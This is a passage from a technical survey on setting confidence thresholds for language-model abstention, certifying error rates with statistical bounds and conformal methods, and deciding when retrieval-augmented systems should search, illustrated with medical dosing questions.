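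The model's confidence is 70% in every row, so no threshold on confidence alone could produce all three decisions. The system also needs an estimate of how likely a search is to help. If a search has an 80% chance of success, answering is best when the penalty for an error is below about 0.8, retrieving is best between 0.8 and about 20, and abstaining is best above 20. At that point, an answer with 97% confidence would still clear the threshold, but the gain from it would be too small to justify the search.

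The second row depends on what the system does after a failed search. If it fell back on its closed-book answer, and that answer still had a 70% chance of being right, retrieving would be worth 0.57, slightly more than answering at once. But a failed search may be a sign that the subject is obscure, in which case 70% is too high.

Ding and colleagues use a simpler rule. They multiply the expected accuracy after retrieval by a discount factor for searching, and retrieve if the result is at least the closed-book accuracy. If retrieval gives 90% accuracy and the discount factor is 0.8, the system retrieves when its closed-book confidence is 72% or lower. The rule suits trivia better than medicine because a wrong answer earns 0 in their setting, so a model never gains by abstaining.

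A system can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a clarifying question, counting the user's time against asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a system weigh the expected gain from the user's reply against the burden of asking. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives without needing to be tuned for each task.

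### When abstaining has a cost

So far abstaining has been free, but in an emergency it isn't, because a system that declines to suggest a dose leaves the doctor with less time to find one. If abstaining costs a, the threshold becomes:

threshold = (c − a) / (1 + c)

With c = 9 and a = 3, the threshold drops from 90% to 60%, so a closed-book answer with a 70% chance of being right is better than none. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) states the same principle in terms of losses. The model should answer if the expected loss from answering is no greater than the cost of refusing.

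A quick search may still be worthwhile. If it has an 80% chance of success and the model falls back on its closed-book answer when it fails, retrieving has an expected value of −0.14, compared with −2.0 for answering immediately. Answering immediately would be better only if the penalty for the search and the delay were more than about 2.2, instead of 0.3. The value of a also depends on who else is available, and is small if a pharmacist is on call and large if nobody is.

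### From an error target to a threshold

It is hard to say how many useful answers are worth one seizure, or to put missed and needless referrals on a single scale. Organisations may find it easier to set a limit, such as "no more than 5% of the answers we give may be wrong". This is a limit on selective risk, which works differently from a threshold set by weighing outcomes against each other.

A limit on the average error rate allows easy questions to make up for risky ones. Suppose a system gives 80 answers with a 99% chance of being right and 20 with a 60% chance. It should make about nine errors in 100 answers, so it meets a 10% limit. But if a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −9 and withholding an answer scores 0, each of the 20 weaker answers has an expected score of −3.0, and the system should have withheld all of them.

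To set a threshold from an error limit, engineers need a calibration set of questions that have known answers, resemble those the system will receive, and were not used to build the score. They run the system on these questions and record each answer's confidence score and whether it was correct. For any candidate threshold, they can then count how many answers would be accepted and how many of those are wrong.

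The observed error rate in a small sample may be low by luck, so the engineers compute an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate exceeds only rarely, for instance in 5% of repeated samples. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a procedure of this kind that uses a bound based on the binomial distribution.

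*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the idea to language models in a method called confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC). CIC uses the uncertainty score only to rank answers, so it works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. If no threshold meets the limit, CIC reports that the limit is unattainable.

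They offer two bounds. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin to the observed error rate. With n accepted answers and 95% confidence, it is:

bound = errors/n + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

The Clopper–Pearson bound comes directly from the binomial distribution. It is the highest true error rate at which a sample with so few errors would occur 5% of the time. It is exact but needs a computer, and it is usually much tighter when errors are rare.

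Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models from before 2025, with semantic entropy over ten samples as the score. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, where models answer in their own words. For each model they split the data in half at random 100 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. These are some of the results for a 5% limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

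| Model and questions | Error rate if it answers everything | Splits in which CIC found a threshold | Error rate among accepted answers | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 100 of 100 | 4.0% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 100 of 100 | 4.4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 66 of 100 | 3.8% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 16.9% | 1 of 100 | 5.7% | 30% |
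| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 14 of 100 | 5.5% | 4% |

CIC worked well for the stronger model. The looser Hoeffding bound never produced a threshold for six of the seven models on TriviaQA at the 5% limit. At a 10% limit, Qwen2.5-14B answered almost every TriviaQA question because its ordinary error rate was already below 10%.

In the last two rows, the error rate is above the limit. CIC rarely found a threshold there, and when it did, the calibration half may have had fewer errors than usual, leaving more in the other half. The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the many times it returns no threshold, so it allows some failures of this kind.

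A certificate also depends on how the evaluators decide which answers are correct. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. That may be good enough for trivia, but similarity measures can miss the difference between two doses, so a hospital would need pharmacists to label its calibration answers.

### How many labelled answers a certificate needs

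The number of labelled answers limits how low a certified error rate can be. These bounds all use 95% confidence and a single threshold chosen in advance:

| Errors among accepted answers | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 300 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 60 in 3,000 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 0 in 299 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0 in 2,995 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The first two samples both have a 2% error rate, but the larger one supports a much stronger claim. For samples without errors, the figures follow from the chance of n correct answers in a row, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if the true error rate is r. With r = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. To certify an error rate below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 accepted answers without an error.

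Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 accepted answers if none are wrong, 473 if one is wrong and 628 if two are. Only accepted answers count, so if the system answers 30% of questions, the team must collect about 1,000 questions to get 300 accepted answers. This is feasible for a hospital pharmacy. Certifying a rate below 0.1% would take about 10,000 questions at the same coverage, and a single error would mean starting again with more data.

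### Why testing many thresholds needs a correction

The table assumes a single threshold, but engineers usually test many and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions. If each test has a chance δ of passing an unsafe threshold by luck, the chance of at least one false pass among K independent tests is 1 − (1 − δ)^K, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). With 20 tests at 5% each, that chance is 64%. Thresholds tested on the same answers aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

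The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of a false pass by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of a false pass instead of 5%. To certify a 1% error rate, a team would then need about 600 accepted answers without an error instead of 299.

Fixed-sequence testing can avoid this drawback. The engineers start with the strictest threshold, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the strictest threshold may accept very few answers. If it accepts ten and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is still 26%, so the sequence would end immediately. It makes sense to begin with a threshold likely to accept a few hundred answers, and to choose it before looking at which ones are correct.

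*Learn then Test* (2021) puts both approaches into one framework. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, correcting for the number of tests. It keeps the thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis.

Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the Bonferroni correction. Their published algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, at the uncorrected level. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and the algorithm doesn't stop. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm as printed. An engineer who wants the guarantee should add the stopping rule or use the correction.

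### Conformal prediction and conformal abstention

Conformal prediction is an older method that uses a calibration set to provide a guarantee. In its standard form, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose an engineer has 99 questions with known answers and wants a system to return a set of answers that has a 90% probability of including the correct one. For each question, the engineer computes a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. The score could be one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The engineer then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

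This works because of exchangeability, the assumption that the new question is the same kind of question as the calibration questions, so that their order carries no information. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces large sets. For the cefepime question, a set containing 500 mg, 1 g, 2 g and 4 g might satisfy the guarantee without helping the doctor.

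Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, adapted the method to systems that give one answer or none. Their system samples several responses and has the model judge which ones match. It picks the response with the most matches and uses the number of matches as the confidence score. A question counts as a loss if the system answers it wrongly. With n calibration questions and a limit α, the system uses the lowest threshold at which:

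(losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With a 5% limit, the method allows up to 49 wrong answers on 999 calibration questions. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, its error rate stayed within the set limits. On a task with long responses, it also led to far fewer abstentions than a score based on token probabilities.

This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A system that answers only 10% of questions can therefore meet a 5% limit even if half of its answers are wrong. CIC limits the share of wrong answers among those given, which is closer to what a doctor reading them needs. The basic version of conformal abstention also keeps to its limit only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too permissive. CIC's theorem limits how often that happens.

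The share of wrong answers among those given is harder to control with conformal methods, because a stricter threshold can raise that share even though it never adds wrong answers. If 3 of 50 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes five correct ones, the error rate rises from 6.0% to 6.7%. To address this, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the chosen threshold is stable when the calibration data change slightly, and derives an error limit from that stability. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an earlier rule can meet its target on the calibration data but miss it in the wider population, and adds a correction.

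*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the same error rate with an approximation that improves as the calibration set grows, so a team with only 300 labelled answers can rely on it less. Conformal methods also don't ensure high accuracy. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) outperformed its competitors across six datasets, but on average only 75.0% of its accepted answers were correct, which is too low for most high-stakes uses.

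### Averages, patients and subgroups

All these guarantees apply to a population of questions as a whole. Suppose a system gives 900 answers about patients with healthy kidneys, with 1% wrong, and 100 about patients with kidney failure, with 30% wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, so it meets a 5% limit while making dangerous mistakes for the patients who most need a correct dose.

Ideally the guarantee would hold for each patient, but this is impossible without assumptions about the data, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. When patients differ in continuous measurements such as weight and creatinine, a calibration set will almost never contain a case exactly like the next patient. A method that guaranteed correct coverage for each patient would have to return an infinitely large set of answers. *Conditional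 predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) proposes a weaker, achievable guarantee that still limits how badly the method can perform for particular kinds of patient.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that withholding uncertain predictions raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups. In some groups, accuracy even fell as the system abstained more, because it withheld a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones. The study tested classifiers rather than chatbots, but the same thing can happen with any score that is overconfident for one group.

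The most direct remedy is a separate threshold for each group. In the kidney example, the threshold for patients with kidney failure would be much stricter, or the system would abstain for all of them if no threshold was safe. But each group needs its own calibration data. To certify a 1% error limit separately for ten groups, a hospital needs about 3,000 accepted answers without an error instead of 300. It also has to choose the groups in advance, so it can still miss one.

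*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a new case comes from and adjusts the threshold accordingly. In a test on detecting language models' false statements, both this method and the standard one caught about the intended share on average, but the standard method's results varied more between mixtures of groups. The guarantee depends on how well calibrated the classifier is, so an engineer would also have to check the calibration.

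### When new questions differ from the calibration set

If the system in the kidney example moves to a kidney ward and half of its answers are about patients with kidney failure, the error rate rises from 3.9% to 15.5%. The model, score and threshold stay the same, but the mix of questions no longer matches the calibration set. Statisticians call this distribution shift.

The guarantee also assumes that the model and its way of sampling answers stay fixed, as Dong and Shinnou state. If a provider updates the model behind a commercial interface, the old certificate no longer applies, even if the new model is better on average.

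Engineers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones and uses its output to set the weights. When the subject changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the resulting answer sets contained the right answer more reliably than those from standard conformal prediction.

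The method is easy to apply because it needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It can't help much if the calibration set has almost nothing like the new questions, because it then has few if any similar examples to give more weight. It also can't detect when correct answers change. If a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a drug, questions about the dose look the same as before, but their old labels are now wrong.

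Oehri and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method, UniCR, "remains valid under distribution shift". UniCR combines token probabilities, agreement between samples, support from retrieved documents and the results of tools such as code tests into one calibrated probability. It then uses conformal risk control to set the threshold. In ordinary tests with a 5% limit on errors, 4.8% to 5.3% of accepted answers were wrong on average. They also held out certain subjects and recent material to simulate a shift, and report that the error rate stayed within its limit while coverage fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

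UniCR's theory doesn't support the claim, because the guarantee for the threshold assumes exchangeability. The paper lists as a limitation that this may fail under a severe shift. The experiments could still show that UniCR works under mild shifts, but the discussion of them includes no table of error rates under each shift.

The printed formula for the threshold is also a problem. With a tolerance of 5%, it sets the threshold so low that about 95% of the wrong calibration answers pass. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since such a threshold is unlikely to have produced the reported error rates, but it means nobody can reproduce the guarantee from the paper. UniCR may be a good way to combine signals, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to stay within an error limit when its questions change.

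The safest response to a shift is to recalibrate with newly labelled answers. A team could have experts check a random sample of recent accepted answers, then recompute the bound and adjust the threshold. If the sample contains 6 errors in 300 answers, the bound is still below a 5% error limit. With 15 errors in 300, the observed rate is already 5%, so the bound exceeds the limit and the threshold has to rise. The team also needs to check some of the withheld answers if it might want to lower the threshold later. Recalibration takes time, and the system may exceed its limit until the new labels are ready.

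### When the score is too weak

A guarantee on the error rate can hold even when the uncertainty score is useless. If the score ranks answers at random, CIC will classify any limit below the model's ordinary error rate as unattainable. With a slightly better score, the system may meet the limit by answering very few questions, as Vicuna-13B did by answering only 4%.

Errors that every sample repeats also set a minimum error rate, because they pass even the strictest threshold on semantic entropy. If 3% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 1%, however much calibration data the team collects. Stated confidence has a similar limit when a model gives its top rating to many wrong answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's test. To reduce the error rate further, engineers need to use a different signal, such as a probe or a second model,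 or retrieve evidence.

### Guarantees in retrieval systems

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) apply conformal methods to the retrieved text in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, aiming for what they call certified RAG. Their system retrieves ten passages and keeps those whose relevance score is above a conformal threshold. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much each passage influenced the generated text, to predict whether the answer agrees with the passages.

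They set the threshold so that a correct passage should pass 90% of the time. As a check, they measured how often at least one passage passed, which should also be close to 90%. It was 91% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, but only 76% and 61% on two sets of financial questions. There, the search program often failed to put a correct passage among the first ten, and the calibration scores did not reflect these failures because they came only from correct passages it had found. On one of the financial sets, filtering lowered the share of answers that agreed with the reference from 65% to 50%, because it removed text that the model could have used. On a set of expert questions, where the search worked well, filtering raised the share from 53% to 60%.

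The certificate is also easy to misread. Conformal prediction gives a 90% chance that a correct passage scores above the threshold, but Geissler and colleagues describe the guarantee as a 90% chance that a passage above the threshold is correct. A search over many questions might return 100 correct and 900 irrelevant passages, with 90 of the correct and 300 of the irrelevant ones scoring above the threshold. The guarantee would hold, but only 23% of the accepted passages would be correct.

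*Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification* (Veselý, 2026), a student research project, studied a system for the Czech nuclear regulator. Some of the regulator's material is classified, so the whole system has to run on its own computers. Before the language model writes anything, a small classifier uses the relevance scores of the retrieved pages to estimate whether the right page is among them. If confidence is high, the model answers. If it is moderate, a second model reads the pages to check whether they are sufficient. If it is low, the system abstains or passes the question to a person.

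Veselý tested the classifier on questions that GPT-4o had written from five regulatory decrees and on questions about subjects the decrees don't cover. With the threshold set to accept 90% of ordinary questions, the classifier let through 12% of the questions the decrees didn't answer. A language model that read the pages to judge them let through 28%, apparently because it mistook text on a related subject for an answer. A classifier that used both signals let through 6%.

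Veselý also used conformal prediction to choose how many pages to retrieve, with separate thresholds for ordinary and reworded questions. The guarantee held almost exactly in both groups. With a 95% target, the retrieved set contained the right page 95.2% of the time. But half of the questions needed 106 pages or more at that target, and such a system normally passes on about ten. At an 80% target the median was eight pages, which is practical but misses the right page for one question in five. The calibration had to leave out questions that the decrees don't answer, since they have no right page. For those, the regulator has to rely on the classifier, which has no guarantee.

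## Using uncertainty to decide when to retrieve

Retrieving documents for every question removes the need to decide when to retrieve, but it uses more tokens because the model has to read the passages as well as the question. Across six sets of questions, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Knowledge* that retrieving every time used an average of 1,202 tokens per question, compared with 529 for answering without documents.

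Retrieval also takes time. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, timed two small open models with and without five retrieved passages. Retrieval added about 3 to 4 seconds to Qwen2.5-7B's answers, which otherwise took 2 to 3 seconds. Llama 3.1 8B took about 10 seconds without retrieval, and retrieval added little more than one second.

Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) compared answers with and without retrieval on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets. Retrieval improved answers on average in all three, but it made little difference to many questions. In HotpotQA, where a question usually needs facts from more than one article, over 30% of answers got worse. The study scored answers by their similarity to a reference answer, so some of these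 drops may be slight. Lin and colleagues describe retrieval as worthwhile when it removes more uncertainty than it adds.

### Being unsure and being helped

A low confidence score suggests that the closed-book answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the documents contain a better one. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) separates these two matters by sorting questions into four cases. The model knows an answer if it gets the question right without any passages, and the passages help if at least one contains the reference answer. *ERA* (2026) uses the same four cases and sets a preferred response for each, which a model then learns to give. The sensible responses are roughly these:

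| | The passages contain the answer | The passages don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Either route works; retrieval costs more but gives the reader a source to check | Answer from memory, because the passages can only distract |
| **The model doesn't know it** | Retrieve | Abstain |

At best, a confidence score identifies the row. The column depends on the documents and the search program.

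A model may be equally uncertain about two doses when the hospital's handbook gives only one of them. Retrieving the handbook can help only with that dose.

A system that searches only when the model is unsure can miss dangerous errors that the model makes confidently. If a regulator has lowered a dose since the model's training, the model may give the old dose with 95% confidence, and the system would never fetch the current label, which would correct it. Likewise, a system that judges uncertainty by comparing samples would not search when the model repeats the same error in every sample.

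A threshold on uncertainty therefore works only if uncertainty and benefit tend to rise together. Wang, Wei and Ling state the condition precisely. If U is the uncertainty score and Δ is the retrieval benefit, there must be a threshold τ such that:

average Δ ≤ 0 for questions with U ≤ τ, and average Δ ≥ 0 for questions with U > τ

The paper presents a breakdown of its results as support for this assumption, but the figures for Llama 3.1 8B are evidence against it. On TriviaQA, the model was uncertain and retrieval made its answer worse on 15.2% of all questions, while it was uncertain and retrieval corrected its answer on only 2.6%. On the other two datasets, retrievalLikewise made more of the uncertain answers worse than it corrected, at 10.2% of all questions against 5.8% and 20.0% against 9.8%. At that threshold, retrieving for the uncertain questions would give worse results than never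 retrieving.

Dado and colleagues tried to predict retrieval benefit directly. They used two models with 8 and 10 billion parameters and two search programs, and measured how well each prediction correlated with the actual benefit, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| What the prediction uses | Correlation with retrieval benefit |
|---|---|
| Word statistics of the question, such as how rare its words are | About 0 to 0.1 |
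| Statistics of the search program's relevance scores | Mostly 0.1 to 0.2 |
| The question and passages, read by a trained model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The fall in token entropy between the closed-book answer and the answer with passages | About 0 to 0.56 |
| The answering model's hidden states, with and without the passages, before it writes | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| The question, the passages and both answers, read by a trained model | 0.45 to 0.89 |

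All the useful predictions in this table need the retrieved passages, so the system can make them only after it has searched. They can help it decide whether to use the passages, but not whether to search for them.

The prediction from hidden states improved the final answers a little. When GPT-4o judged the 10-billion-parameter model's answers to Google search questions, constant retrieval scored 0.477. Using the passages only when the prediction was favourable raised this to about 0.50, and always choosing correctly would have scored 0.558. This selective use generally helped less with a better search program, because it returned fewer bad passages to avoid.

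A fall in uncertainty after retrieval isn't a reliable sign of success. *URAG* (2026) tested several retrieval methods on health questions, separating those the model had already answered correctly from those it had got wrong. Retrieval raised accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but its uncertainty about them stayed the same. A system that kept retrieved passages only if uncertainty fell would have lost many of these improvements.

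### A score on a draft answer

The simplest trigger takes its score from the beginning of a closed-book answer. Wang, Wei and Ling call their version TARG, and it has three steps:

1. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without any documents.
2. The system computes an uncertainty score from those tokens.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the system retrieves five passages and the model answers with them. Otherwise, it answers from memory.

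They compared three scores: average token entropy, disagreement among five short drafts, and the gap between the model's two most likely tokens at each step. They recommend the last of these, because instruction-tuned models often put so much probability on one token that entropy is low almost everywhere. If g is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, the uncertainty at each step is:

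uncertainty = e^(−g/3)

When the top two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 30%, g is 0.69 and the uncertainty is 0.79. When the probabilities are 98% and 1%, g is 4.6 and the uncertainty is 0.22. The system averages these values over the draft.

An engineer can set the threshold to control how often the system searches. To search for 20% of questions, the engineer has the model draft answers to a sample of typical questions and chooses the threshold that 20% of the uncertainty scores exceed. This controls the number of searches but doesn't ensure that they are used for the questions that need them.

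A short draft may also stop too early. An answer that begins "The recommended dose of cefepime for a patient with acute kidney injury is" can use most of its 20 tokens before it reaches the dose. A longer draft would include the dose but take more time.

TARG's reported gains are hard to attribute to retrieval. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 80.8% without retrieval to 83.8% with TARG, although TARG searched for only about 0.1% of the questions. Changing one answer in a thousand can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement must have another cause. In the breakdown described earlier, at least 17.8% of these questions are also classed as uncertain, which is inconsistent with a search rate of 0.1%. The method takes little compute and is easy to try, but engineers should run their own tests of it.

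### Triggers during writing

Deciding once, at the start, whether to retrieve suits short answers. In a longer answer, the model may get the first fact right without searching but need to look up the third, and the right search query may depend on the text it has already written. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues introduced FLARE, a method that searches while the answer is being written.

Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, built a system of the same kind and gives a useful example. The question is which of two films, *Promised Heaven* or *Fire Over England*, had the director who died first. The model has written that Eldar Ryazanov directed the first and died on November 30, 2015, and that William K. Howard directed the second. The system then proceeds as follows:

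1. The model writes a provisional next sentence, which would give the date of Howard's death.
2. The system checks how uncertain that sentence is. FLARE looks for a token whose probability is below a threshold.
3. If the sentence is uncertain, the system turns the gap into a search query, such as "When did William K. Howard die?" FLARE can also search with the sentence itself after removing the doubtful words.
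4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved passages and moves on to the next one.

One weakness is that a long answer gives the trigger many chances to fire needlessly. A token's probability may be low only because several words would fit equally well. If each token has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold for a reason like this, a 50-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one needless search.

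DRAGIN, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses part of this problem by ignoring common words such as "the" and "of". It also builds its query differently, using the model's attention to pick out the earlier words most relevant to the gap.

Dhole replaced FLARE's token probabilities with uncertainty scores based on how much several sampled versions of the sentence differed. On 25 questions, retrieving according to the best of these scores beat constant retrieval, with an F1 of 0.605 against 0.552. F1 measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer, and 1 is a perfect match. On a larger set of 75 questions, constant retrieval did better, averaging 0.581 against 0.561 for the same uncertainty score, but it used 4.6 searches per question instead of 2.2.

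These samples are too small to be conclusive, and the model was a version of GPT-3. But Dhole's conclusion makes sense. Sampling each sentence several times can take more compute than a simple keyword search, so when searches take little compute, it may be better to retrieve every time.

### Decisions learned in training

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues developed at about the same time as FLARE, trains the model itself to decide when to retrieve. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the model learns to write reflection tokens along with its ordinary text. One indicates whether to retrieve, another whether a passage is relevant, and another whether the passage supports the answer. When the model writes the retrieval token, the system runs a search.

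An engineer can still make searches more or less frequent by setting a threshold on the retrieval token's probability. But the model learns when to search from its training examples. If those examples were encyclopedia questions, it may not produce the token when a hospital's own guidelines differ from what it learned, and correcting this would probably require more training.

Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to search. The model reasons in writing and can produce a search query at any point. The system then pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue until it answers. Training rewards a correct final answer, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the searches that led to one.

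Using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search avoids the main weakness of an uncertainty threshold, because the reward depends on whether a search leads to a right answer, not on whether the model was unsure. The result still depends on what the reward includes. The model has no reason to limit its searches unless they are penalized, and no reason to abstain unless abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, note that reinforcement learning can improve results considerably but may take a lot of computation.

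### Whether elaborate triggers beat simple scores

By 2025, researchers had proposed many methods for deciding when to retrieve but had seldom compared them with ordinary uncertainty scores. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 established uncertainty scores and eight recent systems designed for retrieval. All 35 methods used Llama 3.1 8B with keyword search over Wikipedia and were tested on 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each uncertainty score, a small classifier learned when to search.

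Three question sets consist mostly of single-fact questions, and three consist of questions that take several steps to answer. The table below shows the published results averaged within each group. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier to judge how complex a question is, and Rowen Hybrid checks whether answers agree across English and Chinese and across models.

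| Method | Correct, single facts | Correct, several steps | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Constant retrieval | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average token entropy | 48.7% | 29.6% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
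| Rowen Hybrid | 44.9% | 30.0% | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| Perfect choice of when to search once | 56.8% | 37.5% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

For single facts, using average token entropy to decide when to retrieve worked slightly better than any of the elaborate systems and took far fewer calls. FLARE did worse than constant retrieval while searching more than twice as often. Token entropy beat constant retrieval mainly on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.0% with constant retrieval but rose from 63.6% to 65.0% with token entropy.

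On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions need several steps, DRAGIN reached 45.6% and the best of the simple scores reached 38.4%, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the simple scores comparable on such questions. DRAGIN's advantage probably comes from searching several times, since it was poor at recognising what the model already knew. Its AUROC for that was between 0.46 and 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for average token entropy.

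Two details may make the simple scores look better than they are. The researchers tried several classifiers for each score and reported the best. They also seem to have counted a batch of samples as one model call, which understates the computation needed for scores based on repeated sampling. Average token entropy needs only one draft, so the second problem doesn't affect its row in the table.

When a classifier for deciding when to search was trained on one set of questions and used on another, answer quality usually fell by less than 4%, but the number of searches often changed much more. An organisation that applies such a classifier to a new subject should therefore expect to reset its threshold.

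### Decide Then Retrieve

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that needs no training. They begin with a rule for when retrieval is better than memory. The system should search if:

chance that the search finds the right passage × chance that the model then answers correctly > chance that the closed-book answer is correct

If these chances are 80%, 97% and 70%, retrieval gives a 78% chance of a correct answer, so the system should search. If the search finds the right passage only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 68%, slightly below the 70% from memory. The rule assumes that the model always fails when it gets the wrong passages. It also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one, unlike the expected-value rule described earlier.

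In practice, the system estimates only the right-hand side. It writes a closed-book answer, computes the average negative log-likelihood per token and searches if that average exceeds a fixed threshold. It does not estimate whether a search would succeed on that question. At the strictest threshold tested, 0.001, the system skips the search only if the length-normalised confidence is at least 99.9%.

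In the second part of the method, the model writes a short passage that might answer the question, and the system searches once with the question and once with that passage. It then keeps the three documents that best match both. The passage may contain errors, but the system uses it only to find documents.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and then removed the trigger to see how much it contributed:

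| | Exact matches, 7-billion-parameter model | Exact matches, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 22.8% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary constant retrieval | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Two-way search for every question | 37.84% | 39.84% |
| Two-way search with the trigger | 37.87% | 40.27% |

For the smaller model, almost all of the improvement came from better search, and the trigger added only 0.03 percentage points. The trigger added 0.43 points for the larger model, which has more stored knowledge and so can be harmed more by distracting passages. With the trigger, the system still searched for 92% of questions with the smaller model and 84% with the larger one.

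Asking a model whether a search was necessary worked badly. The 7-billion-parameter model triggered a search for 0.1% of questions, although its closed-book answers were right only 23% of the time. A 72-billion-parameter judge triggered a search for 51%, but the results were still no better than searching for every question.

### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

All these triggers treat uncertainty as one quantity. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, University of Glasgow, July 2026) proposes splitting it in two, using football coaches as an example. The training text may hardly mention the coach of Forest Green Rovers, an obscure team, so the model lacks the knowledge and should search. The training text names many Chelsea coaches from different years, so the model has several competing answers and may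 be able to choose between them by reasoning about dates.

The proposed system has two probes that read the model's hidden states in one forward pass. The first estimates how often the fact occurs in the training text, and the system retrieves when a low estimate indicates missing knowledge. The second estimates the entropy of the competing versions of the fact, and the system reasons for longer when high entropy indicates a conflict. If neither probe indicates a problem, the system answers directly.

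This gives staff a clearer reason for each search than a single score does. But reasoning can't resolve every conflict. If a club appoints a new coach after the model's training, none of the names the model learned will be right. If the training text contains both an old and a new dose of a drug, the model's reasoning may lead to the old one. In medicine and law, it would be safer to retrieve in both kinds of case and treat the conflict as a warning to check dates.

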